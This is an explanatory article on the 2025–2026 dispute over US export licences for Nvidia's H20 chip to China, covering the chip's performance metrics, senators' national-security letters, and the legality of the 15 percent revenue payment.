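# Senate Democrats' opposition to Nvidia H20 chip sales to China, 2025 to 2026

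## The H20 chip and the US rules on selling it to China, to July 2025

The H20 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip that the US company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with computing power just under US limits for chips sold there. In April 2025 President Donald Trump's administration halted the sales by requiring an export licence, which the government grants case by case. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, and other senior Senate Democrats objected on national-security grounds. They added legal objections in August, after Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales, and bills in Congress followed.

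### Why the United States limits AI chip exports to China

Before 2018, US policy let firms across the semiconductor industry sell a range of products in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. These sales earned the firms revenue and helped China develop its own competitive capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules and issues licences, introduced the first broad limits on AI chips in October 2022.

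The official reasons for the controls are military. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which puts commercial technology to military use, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it added that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design of weapons and surveillance systems. The agency also said that it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so it set thresholds that left weaker chips on the market.

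In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire describes a wider aim of preserving the US lead in AI by keeping China from getting enough chips to develop or run models at scale. On that view, even a chip used only for commercial chatbots matters if China can buy it in quantity.

In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a version of its flagship H100 that fell just below the thresholds in the 2022 US export rule. Chinese firms could buy it for almost seven months before the US government issued a new rule in October 2023 that covered it. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the second rule.

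### How the October 2023 rule measures a chip

The rule's main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). The formula starts from the multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of these steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheet speeds already include this doubling, so in practice the advertised speed only needs to be multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip is processing. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by bit length puts the speeds on one scale. If the results differ, the highest counts.

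A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could sell smaller chips that each stay below the TPP limit, and the buyer could link more of them together.

Among chips meant for data centres, the rule covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

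*The H20 Problem*, published in April 2025 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second (teraflops) on 16-bit numbers and 296 on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either speed by its bit length (148 × 16 or 296 × 8) gives 2,368, which is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below 2,400.

Because the H20's figure of 2,368 is above 1,600, its density matters too. To stay outside the rule, it needs a density below 3.2, which requires more than 740 square millimetres of silicon (2,368 ÷ 3.2). The rule would have covered a small chip of the same speed. The H20 is a slowed-down member of Nvidia's Hopper generation, a family of large chips that includes the H100.

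Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 teraflops at 8 bits, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. The rule uses the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high at 1,979 teraflops and gives a TPP of 15,832.

| | Teraflops at 8 bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for chips with a density of 3.2 or more | 200 | 1,600 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 |
| Limit for chips with a density of 1.6 or more | 300 | 2,400 |
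| Limit for all data-centre chips | 600 | 4,800 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 |

By this measure, the H100 has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20. The 2023 limits set no threshold for memory speed.

### Training and inference

Training builds an AI model, and inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Training uses thousands of chips together for weeks or months and is usually limited by processing power, which TPP measures, so the H20 is poorly suited to training.

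During inference, memory speed generally limits how fast a language model can write its answer, because the model writes piece by piece and the chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory again for each piece. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second and its processors can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second, or about 590 operations per byte. Writing an answer for a single user takes only about two operations per byte at 8-bit precision. Serving many users at once raises that number, but memory generally remains the bottleneck. Even with memory no faster than the H100's, a chip with 296 teraflops could perform 88 operations per byte. Nvidia could therefore remove 85 percent of the processing power, keep fast memory, and lose little speed in writing answers.

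The H20 is at a disadvantage in other parts of running a model. A model reads the user's prompt before it writes anything, and the Institute for Progress notes in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that this stage depends on processing power.

The claim that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference by about 20 percent recurs throughout the dispute. It comes from *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), an article that the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis published on 9 November 2023. Nvidia had samples at the time but had not begun mass production, so the figure cannot reflect experience in Chinese data centres. IFP repeats the figure but cites the same article, so it does not provide a second estimate. The figure is plausible for work limited by memory speed, but it is not a general ranking of the two chips.

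### Sales under President Biden's rules

Nvidia sold the H20 to China lawfully while Joe Biden was president because the chip was below the 2023 export limits. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made a million H20s in 2024. In December of that year, the Biden administration barred separate sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, but the ban did not cover chips with the memory already built in. By the spring of 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or roughly 1.3 million chips.

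A separate rule forbids the export of chips such as the H20, whatever their TPP, for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as any system that reaches 200 petaflops (200,000 teraflops) in single-precision, or 32-bit, arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would be enough to reach that threshold. To comply, the three buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 separate clusters, although large clusters are more efficient. IFP also argued that Tencent had probably broken the rule already, since training its Hunyuan-Large model on a permitted number of H20s would have taken at least four months.

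The calculation uses the H20's speed in a reduced-precision format, 74 teraflops. Using its full 32-bit speed of 44 teraflops raises the threshold to about 4,500 chips, which hardly weakens the argument when 1.3 million were on order. But the argument remains an inference from the size of the orders and one model's training needs, and nobody had inspected the data centres.

### Elizabeth Warren's letters of February and April 2025

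Early pressure to restrict the H20 came from both parties. On 3 February 2025 Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, calling for a ban on the H20 and comparable inference chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised Washington with AI models trained largely on Nvidia chips. Four days before the senators' letter, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China had sent a similar appeal to the national security adviser.

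Warren wrote again in April, this time alone, as ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the Senate Banking Committee. Her office released the letter on 14 April, though it is dated 15 April. She was responding to a report that the Commerce Department had shelved a planned H20 restriction, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had attended a $1 million-a-head dinner with Trump and had reportedly promised to build more data centres in the United States.

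In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published in full, Warren's central argument is that earlier models owed their performance mainly to training chips, whereas new "reasoning" models such as DeepSeek's R1 depend on inference chips like the H20. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and their results improve with the computing power they use to do so. Warren goes too far in calling the H20 a "bespoke" inference chip, since Nvidia made it by slowing down a general-purpose one. But her main point holds, because inference had become part of developing models as well as running them. Developers now use it to generate training data and to improve models by trial and error. A rule that counted only processing power did not account for the role of inference.

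Warren also wrote that some of the buyers had ties to the Chinese military and that the orders came to more AI chips than China could make for itself. She argued that Nvidia was filling these orders at the expense of US start-ups, at a time when its newest processors had a backlog to the end of 2025. She wrote that the Biden administration had restricted the memory but "did not finish the job".

### The licence requirement of April 2025

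By then officials had already told Nvidia, on 9 April, that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to the company's quarterly results (Nvidia, 2025). The public learned of this from a company filing in mid-April, after Warren had released her letter. The April letter therefore cannot have caused the restriction. Her February letter may have contributed, though no public evidence shows that it did.

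The government cited the supercomputer rule as its reason for the H20 requirement, according to an Nvidia disclosure that IFP reported in a note added to its paper. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, and equivalent products.

Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, according to DatacenterDynamics' *US govt imposes restrictions on Nvidia H20s*. The actual charge, for unsold stock and purchase commitments, was $4.5 billion. That quarter, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It forecast about $8 billion in lost H20 revenue for the following quarter. These sums can't meaningfully be added together, because the charge is a cost and the other figures are sales.

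Press accounts disagree on the date of the restriction. The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors* places it in May, but Nvidia's own statement confirms that it was 9 April.

### The July reversal

Huang had long opposed the controls. According to Fortune (2025), he believed they encourage Chinese alternatives and shut US companies out of the market. He met Trump in Washington in July 2025, and mid-month Nvidia and AMD announced that the government would let them resume selling the H20 and the MI308.

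The licence requirement stayed in place, but the administration was now willing to grant licences. Deliveries did not restart at once. On 11 August Nvidia said it had not shipped an H20 to China "for months", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, told CNBC that the renewed sales were linked to a trade agreement with China on rare-earth magnets. Manufacturers need these magnets for electric motors and many weapons, and China dominates their production. He was giving a commercial reason for easing a restriction that the government had imposed on security grounds three months earlier. On 28 July five Democratic senators, including Schumer and Warren, wrote to him to demand that he reverse the decision.

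## The July 2025 letter and the national-security argument

The senators' letter of 28 July 2025 carried the names of the Senate minority leader and four senior Democrats on the committees that oversee defence, intelligence and export controls. Senator Mark Warner's office's *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s Decision* (2025) gives their posts:

- Chuck Schumer of New York, Senate minority leader
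- Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chairman of the Select Committee on Intelligence
- Jack Reed of Rhode Island, ranking member of the Armed Services Committee
- Chris Coons of Delaware, ranking member of the Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense
- Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, ranking member of the Banking Committee

The senators asked Howard Lutnick to "swiftly reverse course" on the H20 and AMD's MI308. They argued that limited access to advanced chips holds back Chinese AI, that these two chips do things Chinese chips cannot, and that China's eagerness to buy them shows their value. They also objected that the administration's July reversal contradicted its own positions and traded away a security control without consulting Congress.

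Schumer had made a blunter case on the Senate floor a week earlier. He said that Beijing was playing Trump, that the H20 was among the best chips on the market, and that China had caught up with DeepSeek "by using these chips" (Congressional Record, 2025). He overstated both technical points. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power, and DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it trained V3, the base model for its R1 reasoning model, on H800s, though H20s may still have helped with R1.

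Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, ranking member of the Foreign Relations Committee, sent Lutnick a separate letter dated 29 July. Shaheen (2025) complained that the administration had apparently secured nothing in return, and that China had tightened its own controls on battery technology the same day. She asked for answers by 15 August on what the administration had sought and obtained, how it would keep the chips from helping China's military, and what its strategy was for winning the AI competition. Lutnick had already named rare-earth magnets as the return. Her complaint is also hard to reconcile with the five senators' objection to making such a trade at all.

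### Whether chips are what holds China back

The senators called restricted access to leading-edge chips "the defining barrier" to Chinese parity in AI. McGuire supports this view, arguing that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, but trails in hardware. He adds that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. DeepSeek's statements are better evidence than the opinions of people who favour the controls, because the controls were meant to hold the company back.

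Shaheen drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, writing that its success showed China's "diminishing reliance on the most advanced AI chips". If she was right, weaker chips such as the H20 matter more than their specifications suggest, but limits on the strongest chips are less of a barrier than her colleagues claimed.

Nvidia said the H20 controls "didn't slow China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*. But the licence requirement dated only from April 2025, and Chinese firms still had the H20s they had bought before then. A few months of progress with existing stock is weak evidence about the effect of a lasting ban.

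A more modest version of the senators' claim is easier to defend. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

### The H20 against Chinese chips

The administration disputed the claim that the H20 offers China something it cannot make. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested on 15 July that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, already had an equivalent, as did others, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Lutnick said on 23 July that the H20 was comparable to Huawei's best, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China*.

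The senators had a case when the chips are compared one to one. DeepSeek researchers found that Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs 60 percent as well as an H100, McGuire writes. The H20 has far less processing power than the 910C but faster memory. The 910C's memory delivers about 3.2 trillion bytes a second, according to specifications from the research group Epoch AI. That is slightly less than the H100's 3.35 trillion, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* repeats the claim that the H20 has a 20 percent lead over the H100 and adds that it has 25 percent less delay between pieces of text. Both figures are for small batches, when the chip is serving few users at once.

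Ten days before the senators' letter, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), had argued that quantity mattered too. In a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he wrote that the H20 should be compared with chips available in China "at a relevant scale", and that comparing it with better American chips was "the wrong comparison". He cited testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Chinese companies had ordered roughly 1.3 million H20s that spring.

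Kessler's estimate was probably too low. McGuire reports other estimates of 300,000 to 400,000 chips and treats 800,000 as an aggressive assumption. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025. The table converts the H20 order and the lowest and highest estimates into H100 equivalents, treating every Huawei chip as a 910C.

| | Chips | Processing power, in H100s | Memory speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
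| H20s on order, spring 2025 | 1.3 million | 194,000 | More than 1.3 million |
| Huawei's 2025 output, Kessler | 200,000 | 120,000 | 191,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 output, Epoch AI | 800,000 | 480,000 | 764,000 |

The H20 order exceeded Huawei's entire output for the year in combined memory speed on either estimate, but in combined processing power only on Kessler's. Memory speed is usually the main limit in inference, so the senators were right about inference at scale. Bessent was right that Huawei had a chip of similar or greater power, but his test for allowing sales was whether an equivalent chip existed, which did not account for how many China could make.

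High-bandwidth memory, which comes attached to every H20, is also what China's chip industry lacks most. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives the higher estimate of Chinese capacity, that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it gave all its advanced production to Huawei. But a die is only the processing part of a chip, and each one needs high-bandwidth memory beside it. McGuire cites an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it would not have enough of that memory.

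Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show the same shortage. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, which together would have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. About half of them use slower memory. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950DT, has more than three times the H20's processing speed, and its memory is faster than the H100's, so the H20 no longer outclasses the best Chinese design. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them in 2026, a quarter of the number of H20s on order in 2025.

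### What China's demand shows

The senators wrote that the importance China places on getting the H20 demonstrates what the chip can do, and that this should be the main factor in any decision. Chinese companies' orders show that they found the chip useful, but not that it had a military use, since a company running chatbots for millions of people would want the same chip.

The Chinese government's behaviour is harder to interpret. After Lutnick said in July that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, Beijing discouraged companies from ordering H20s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. McGuire thinks China's refusal is almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get stronger chips. He may be right, given the shortage. But if buying a chip and refusing it both count as proof of its value,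 China's attitude is no longer evidence either way. The production figures are stronger evidence for the senators' case.

### The April restriction and the AI Action Plan

The charge that the administration had contradicted itself is well founded. In April it told Nvidia that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the licence requirement would last "for the indefinite future", Export Compliance Daily reported. In June Bessent assured Congress that the administration was not easing chip controls, and cited the H20, "a very upper-end chip", as proof. A month later David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called it "a heavily deprecated chip", although the H20 had not changed. Lutnick explained the shift by saying that the H20 had become Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Huawei had caught up, but the gap between Nvidia's best chips and the H20 does not affect what the H20 can do in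 China.

The AI Action Plan provides weaker support for the senators' argument. Trump issued this statement of AI policy after the July reversal, in the week before the senators wrote. They said the reversal undermined the plan's promise of stronger export controls on computing power. Nvidia told Nextgov that the criticism was itself inconsistent with the plan (*Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*, 2025). Both sides can quote the plan because it combines American leadership in semiconductors with keeping US innovations from adversaries who would use them against US security. According to Axios, the senators also objected to the plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

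### Trading a security control

Bessent said of the H20 restriction, "You might say that that was a negotiating chip," and said the administration had used it in trade talks with China in Geneva in May and London in June. The United States had historically kept security-related export controls out of such talks. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make these controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded".

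Two House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, accused the administration of misleading Congress. In a letter of 27 July (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), they contrasted Bessent's words with Kessler's testimony of 12 June. Meeks had asked Kessler whether he had approved any controls to gain leverage in trade talks. Kessler denied it and said that BIS imposes controls on security and foreign-policy grounds. The two statements can both be true, because a government can restrict a chip for security reasons and later decide to trade the restriction away.

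That possibility worried the senators, who wrote that the administration should not treat technological advantages "as if they are concessions in a trade negotiation". The administration could have made a stronger case by pointing out that the rare-earth magnets it wanted have military uses, so it was arguably trading one security interest for another. Whether the exchange was worth it depends on how many chips and magnets changed hands, and the senators didn't have those figures.

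Padilla expected the H20 approvals to damage US credibility, asking why allies should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China if Washington was ready to trade its restrictions away. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies made a similar prediction in Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* (2025). Neither reported that an allied government had actually refused.

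The senators also objected that the administration had not consulted Congress. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks cited a New York Times report that Trump had made the decision by the end of an hour-long meeting with Jensen Huang, and inferred that he had not consulted the relevant departments either. The Commerce Department said it would weigh each licence application with experts across the government (Combs, *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*). But by then Nvidia had already announced that the government had assured it of the licences.

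### The case for the sales

The administration's central argument was that selling the H20 would keep China dependent on American technology. Developers write AI software for particular chips, and Nvidia's programming tools are much more mature than Huawei's. A company that has built its systems with Nvidia's tools has to rework its code to switch. Lutnick wanted to sell China enough chips to keep its developers on American technology while staying "one step ahead" of what China could build. Nvidia likewise said that the H20 "helps America win the support of developers worldwide".

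Lutnick's formula is close to Moolenaar's. In his letter, Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to set its limit slightly above current Chinese capability and raise it as that capability improved. Both men would have let China buy chips slightly better than its own, but they disagreed about whether the H20 fit that description. Moolenaar included production volume in the comparison.

Keeping China dependent on Nvidia's chips works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy them. In December 2025, after Trump had agreed to let China buy the much stronger H200, Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). An Nvidia spokesperson has since undercut the company's own argument by telling The Wire China that leading Chinese models are optimised to run on domestic hardware. If so, years of access to Nvidia's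 chips did not stop Chinese developers from preparing to do without them.

The administration also argued that a ban would help Huawei. Sacks said that the government did not want to "create demand for Huawei". Bessent feared that Chinese chips would replace American ones around the world in a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Moolenaar answered that Huawei could not make enough chips to replace the H20s, and the production estimates support this. Huawei cannot get enough memory for the chips it already wants to build, so extra demand would do little to help it.

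The argument is stronger over a longer period, because assured customers give Huawei and its suppliers money and a reason to expand. Combs cites a report in which the investment bank Jefferies said strict US controls had pushed China to build up its own chipmaking. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to nearly double in 2026, but its chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The evidence so far favors the opponents of the sales on this point, although nobody can know how fast Huawei would have grown if H20s had been freely on sale.

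Nvidia also said that the H20 "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the US government had full visibility of every transaction. Moolenaar and Shaheen both asked Lutnick how he would keep the chips from the Chinese military. Nvidia's assurance does not answer that question, because seeing a sale does not show what the buyer later runs on the chip.

### Democrats and H20 sales under Biden

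The Commerce Department replied to the senators that the Biden administration had not imposed "any restrictions on the H20 whatsoever" and that the Trump administration was the first to require a licence. This is nearly right, since only the supercomputer rule limited the chip's use under Biden.

Warren has the best defence against the charge of inconsistency. Her letters of February and April 2025 called for H20 restrictions before the public knew of any, and the second also faulted the Biden administration. On 11 July, days before the reversal, she and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, urged Huang not to undermine the controls during his upcoming trip to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip* (2025). But she did all of this after Biden had left office, and it does not defend the other four signers. In his office's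 *Senator Coons statement on President Trump’s decision*, Chris Coons credited the Biden administration with putting the United States ahead in AI and said that Trump was "throwing that all away", without mentioning that Biden had allowed the same sales.

The Democrats had a reason to change their minds. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the month Biden left office, and reasoning models made inference chips more valuable. The charge is a fair criticism of the senators' account, but it doesn't affect whether the sales were wise.

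### Republican and expert opposition

Moolenaar had "strongly supported" the April restriction, and his letter shows that the objection was not just partisan. His letter was also more specific than what the Democratic senators wrote, asking how many H20s would go to China and to whom, what had changed since April, and how much the Chinese military would gain if someone diverted the chips. Josh Hawley, who had joined Warren's February letter, was milder. He called the July decision "not my favorite thing" and said that without controls on chips, the United States would need controls on data centres.

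Twenty national-security specialists wrote to Lutnick on the same day as the five senators. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published their letter. Only half of the signers listed a former government or military post, although press reports described them as former officials. The signers included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Diana Banks Thompson, a Pentagon official under Barack Obama. Others came from think tanks, a magazine and an investment firm.

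The signatories argued that chips sold to civilian companies would reach the Chinese military, and cited a State Department official's claim that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. They also repeated, without qualification, the claim from IFP's *The H20 Problem* that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference. Tim Fist, who co-wrote that paper, signed the letter, and Moolenaar relied on the same paper for his claim about Chinese supercomputers. The breadth of the opposition is therefore better evidence that the critics agreed politically than that they reached the same technical findings independently.

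The specialists also made an economic argument, as Warren had, that selling chips to China would leave fewer for American buyers. They pointed out that the H20 uses many of the same components and packaging facilities as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. This argument applies only to newly made H20s. Selling China the unsold H20s that Nvidia had written off after the April restriction would have taken nothing from American customers.

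## The 15 percent payment, the legal objection and what became of the money

The administration promised the licences in July 2025 but held them back for several weeks. According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Trump and Jensen Huang agreed on 6 August that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. Bloomberg reported the deal on 10 August in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025).

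Trump confirmed the deal at a press conference the next day. He said he had first wanted 20 percent and Huang had negotiated him down to 15, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune. He also called the H20 "obsolete". Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the deal as "the model and the beta test" for other industries, according to Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025). But White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out whether the deal was legal and how it would operate.

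### The letter of 15 August

On 15 August, Jeanne Shaheen joined the five senators who had written in July in sending their objections to Trump himself. *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office, summarises the letter. The senators repeated their security argument and named hypersonic weapons, communications, surveillance and battlefield decision-making as military uses of advanced AI chips. They cited no case of China using an H20 for any of these.

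Their new complaint was about the money. They called the payment "a commission on a sale of AI-enabling technology" to America's main competitor, and warned that it might violate the statutory ban on licence fees and possibly the Constitution. According to Nextgov's *Senate Democrats decry Trump decision to allow advanced chip sales to China* (2025) and Hansen, writing for MeriTalk, they asked the administration to explain by 22 August:

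- who had negotiated the 15 percent
- which laws and other factors the negotiators had considered, and who had decided that the deal complied with US statutes and international obligations
- how the government would calculate and collect the money, and what it would spend it on
- which other companies might get similar terms

The complaint about a commission is stronger than the list of military uses because it does not depend on what the H20 can do. A payment to the US Treasury does not make a dangerous chip less dangerous in Chinese hands, and if the chip is harmless, the government has no security reason to require a licence and so no basis for charging for one. The administration could answer that the risk was small and that the public should get something for accepting it. But officials have to judge that risk under export-control law, and a government that earns money from each approval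 has a reason to judge it leniently.

White House spokesman Kush Desai told CNBC, in a report that Vietnam Star republished, that it was "quite rich" for Democrats to object after ignoring H20 sales under Biden. Nvidia again denied that the H20 helps any military and said banning it had cost American taxpayers billions of dollars, according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal*. Neither response addressed whether the payment was legal. The administration does not appear to have published a formal answer to the senators' questions.

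### The ban on licence fees

BIS issues export licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Nvidia and AMD needed licences to sell the chips in China, and the government wanted a share of those sales. The senators were concerned that this share amounted to a fee connected with the applications.

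The best evidence for the connection came from Trump, who said he had told Huang to "pay us as a country something because I'm giving you a release". Fifteen House Democrats quoted the remark in a letter to Trump on 11 September, which Representative Linda Sánchez's office (2025) published. They cited the fee ban, 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), and asked for a briefing on the deal's legal basis.

One possible defence is that the companies volunteered the money in a separate agreement. Thea Kendler, a former senior export-control official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky" even for a side deal. The ban uses the broad words "in connection with" and makes no exception for applicants who agree to pay. Nvidia's own account also weakens the claim that the payment was voluntary. In its August filing, quoted by Capital Brief, the company wrote only that officials had "expressed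 an expectation" of receiving 15 percent.

No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A ruling could be difficult to get because ECRA shields BIS from the usual form of judicial review. Dong's *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) argues that judges can still step in when an agency plainly violates a specific prohibition, and that the fee ban is specific enough.

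### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from ..." The House Democrats cited *United States v. IBM* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal tax on insurance for export shipments violated the clause, even though the tax fell on the insurance policies and not on the goods. A charge on the revenue from an export sale is arguably closer to a tax on the goods than a charge on their insurance is.

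The government may charge exporters for services such as the use of a dock, but the Supreme Court requires a "user fee" to match what the exporter uses. In 1998 it struck down a charge on cargo leaving US ports that Congress had called a user fee, because the charge "bears the indicia of a tax" (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*). A 15 percent payment on $1 billion of chips would be a hundred times the payment on $10 million, but reviewing the larger licence does not cost BIS a hundred times as much. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he did not see how anyone could describe the chip payments as a user fee.

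Clark Packard of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that the deal might survive on several grounds. One was *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918), in which the Supreme Court allowed a tax on the income of a company that mainly exported goods. That case is a poor match because the tax in *Peck* applied to corporations generally and to their whole net income, whereas the 15 percent applied to two companies' revenue from particular chips sold to one country.

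Packard also pointed out that the Export Clause restricts Congress, while here the president was imposing the charge. As Packard partly acknowledged, this reply creates a larger problem than it solves, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. If the payment is a tax, Trump needed a law authorising it, whether or not the clause applied.

His argument about geography is much stronger. Nvidia and AMD have their H20 and MI308 chips made mainly in Taiwan and can ship them to China from there, so they may never be "exported from any State". CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* raises the same problem. Dong, who considers the payments illegal, concedes that some rulings support the narrow reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

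ECRA's fee ban applies regardless of where the chips shipped from, because US export controls cover many foreign-made products with American content and Nvidia needed a US licence in either case. The senators therefore had a stronger case under ECRA than under the Constitution.

### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy. Nvidia and AMD would meet this test most easily because they faced the charge. But a victory could cost them the licences, and the Cato Institute suggests that they may also have feared retaliation from the White House. Fortune reported that Nvidia warned investors that a government request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

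Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs, including rival chip sellers in China, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI developers whose Chinese competitors would get more chips, and buyers whose own orders the China sales might delay. They would have difficulty challenging the payment because their injury comes from the licences. Dong answers that Trump would not have granted the licences without the payment, and his remarks support her. But Nvidia had announced in July that the government would grant them, weeks before anyone mentioned 15 percent in public. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the licences would have come anyway.

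States that tax Nvidia's profits have a more direct complaint, because a payment to the federal government would reduce the profits they can tax. Their claim depends on Nvidia making the payment.

Shareholders could object that executives had given away revenue, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that shareholders might prefer 85 percent of the China sales to none. Two Nvidia shareholders went to a Delaware state court in January 2026, after Trump had announced a similar arrangement for the H200. They argued that ECRA forbids such payments but asked only to see company records, so a victory would leave the arrangement in place.

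### What Nvidia and AMD sold

The 15 percent payment appears never to have become a regulation. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 27 August 2025 that the government had not published one, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences, which covered only certain products and customers, though it did sell some of its stock outside China.

Sales to China barely recovered. By 26 October Nvidia had earned about $50 million from H20s under the licences, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to 25 January 2026, gives the total as about $60 million. That is 1.3 percent of the $4.6 billion in H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter when the April restriction took effect.

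AMD did better. It reported about $390 million in MI308 revenue from China for the last quarter of 2025, according to its AMD results. At 15 percent, the government's share would be:

$390 million × 0.15 = $58.5 million

The table compares this with Nvidia's licensed sales and with what the government might have expected when Trump made the deal. The first row combines the H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter to April 2025 with the $2.5 billion worth it could not ship. The Philadelphia Inquirer likewise estimated that Nvidia would have owed $1.1 billion.

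| | Revenue | 15 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales and blocked orders, quarter to April 2025 | $7.1 billion | $1.07 billion |
| H20 sales under the August licences, to January 2026 | $60 million | $9 million |
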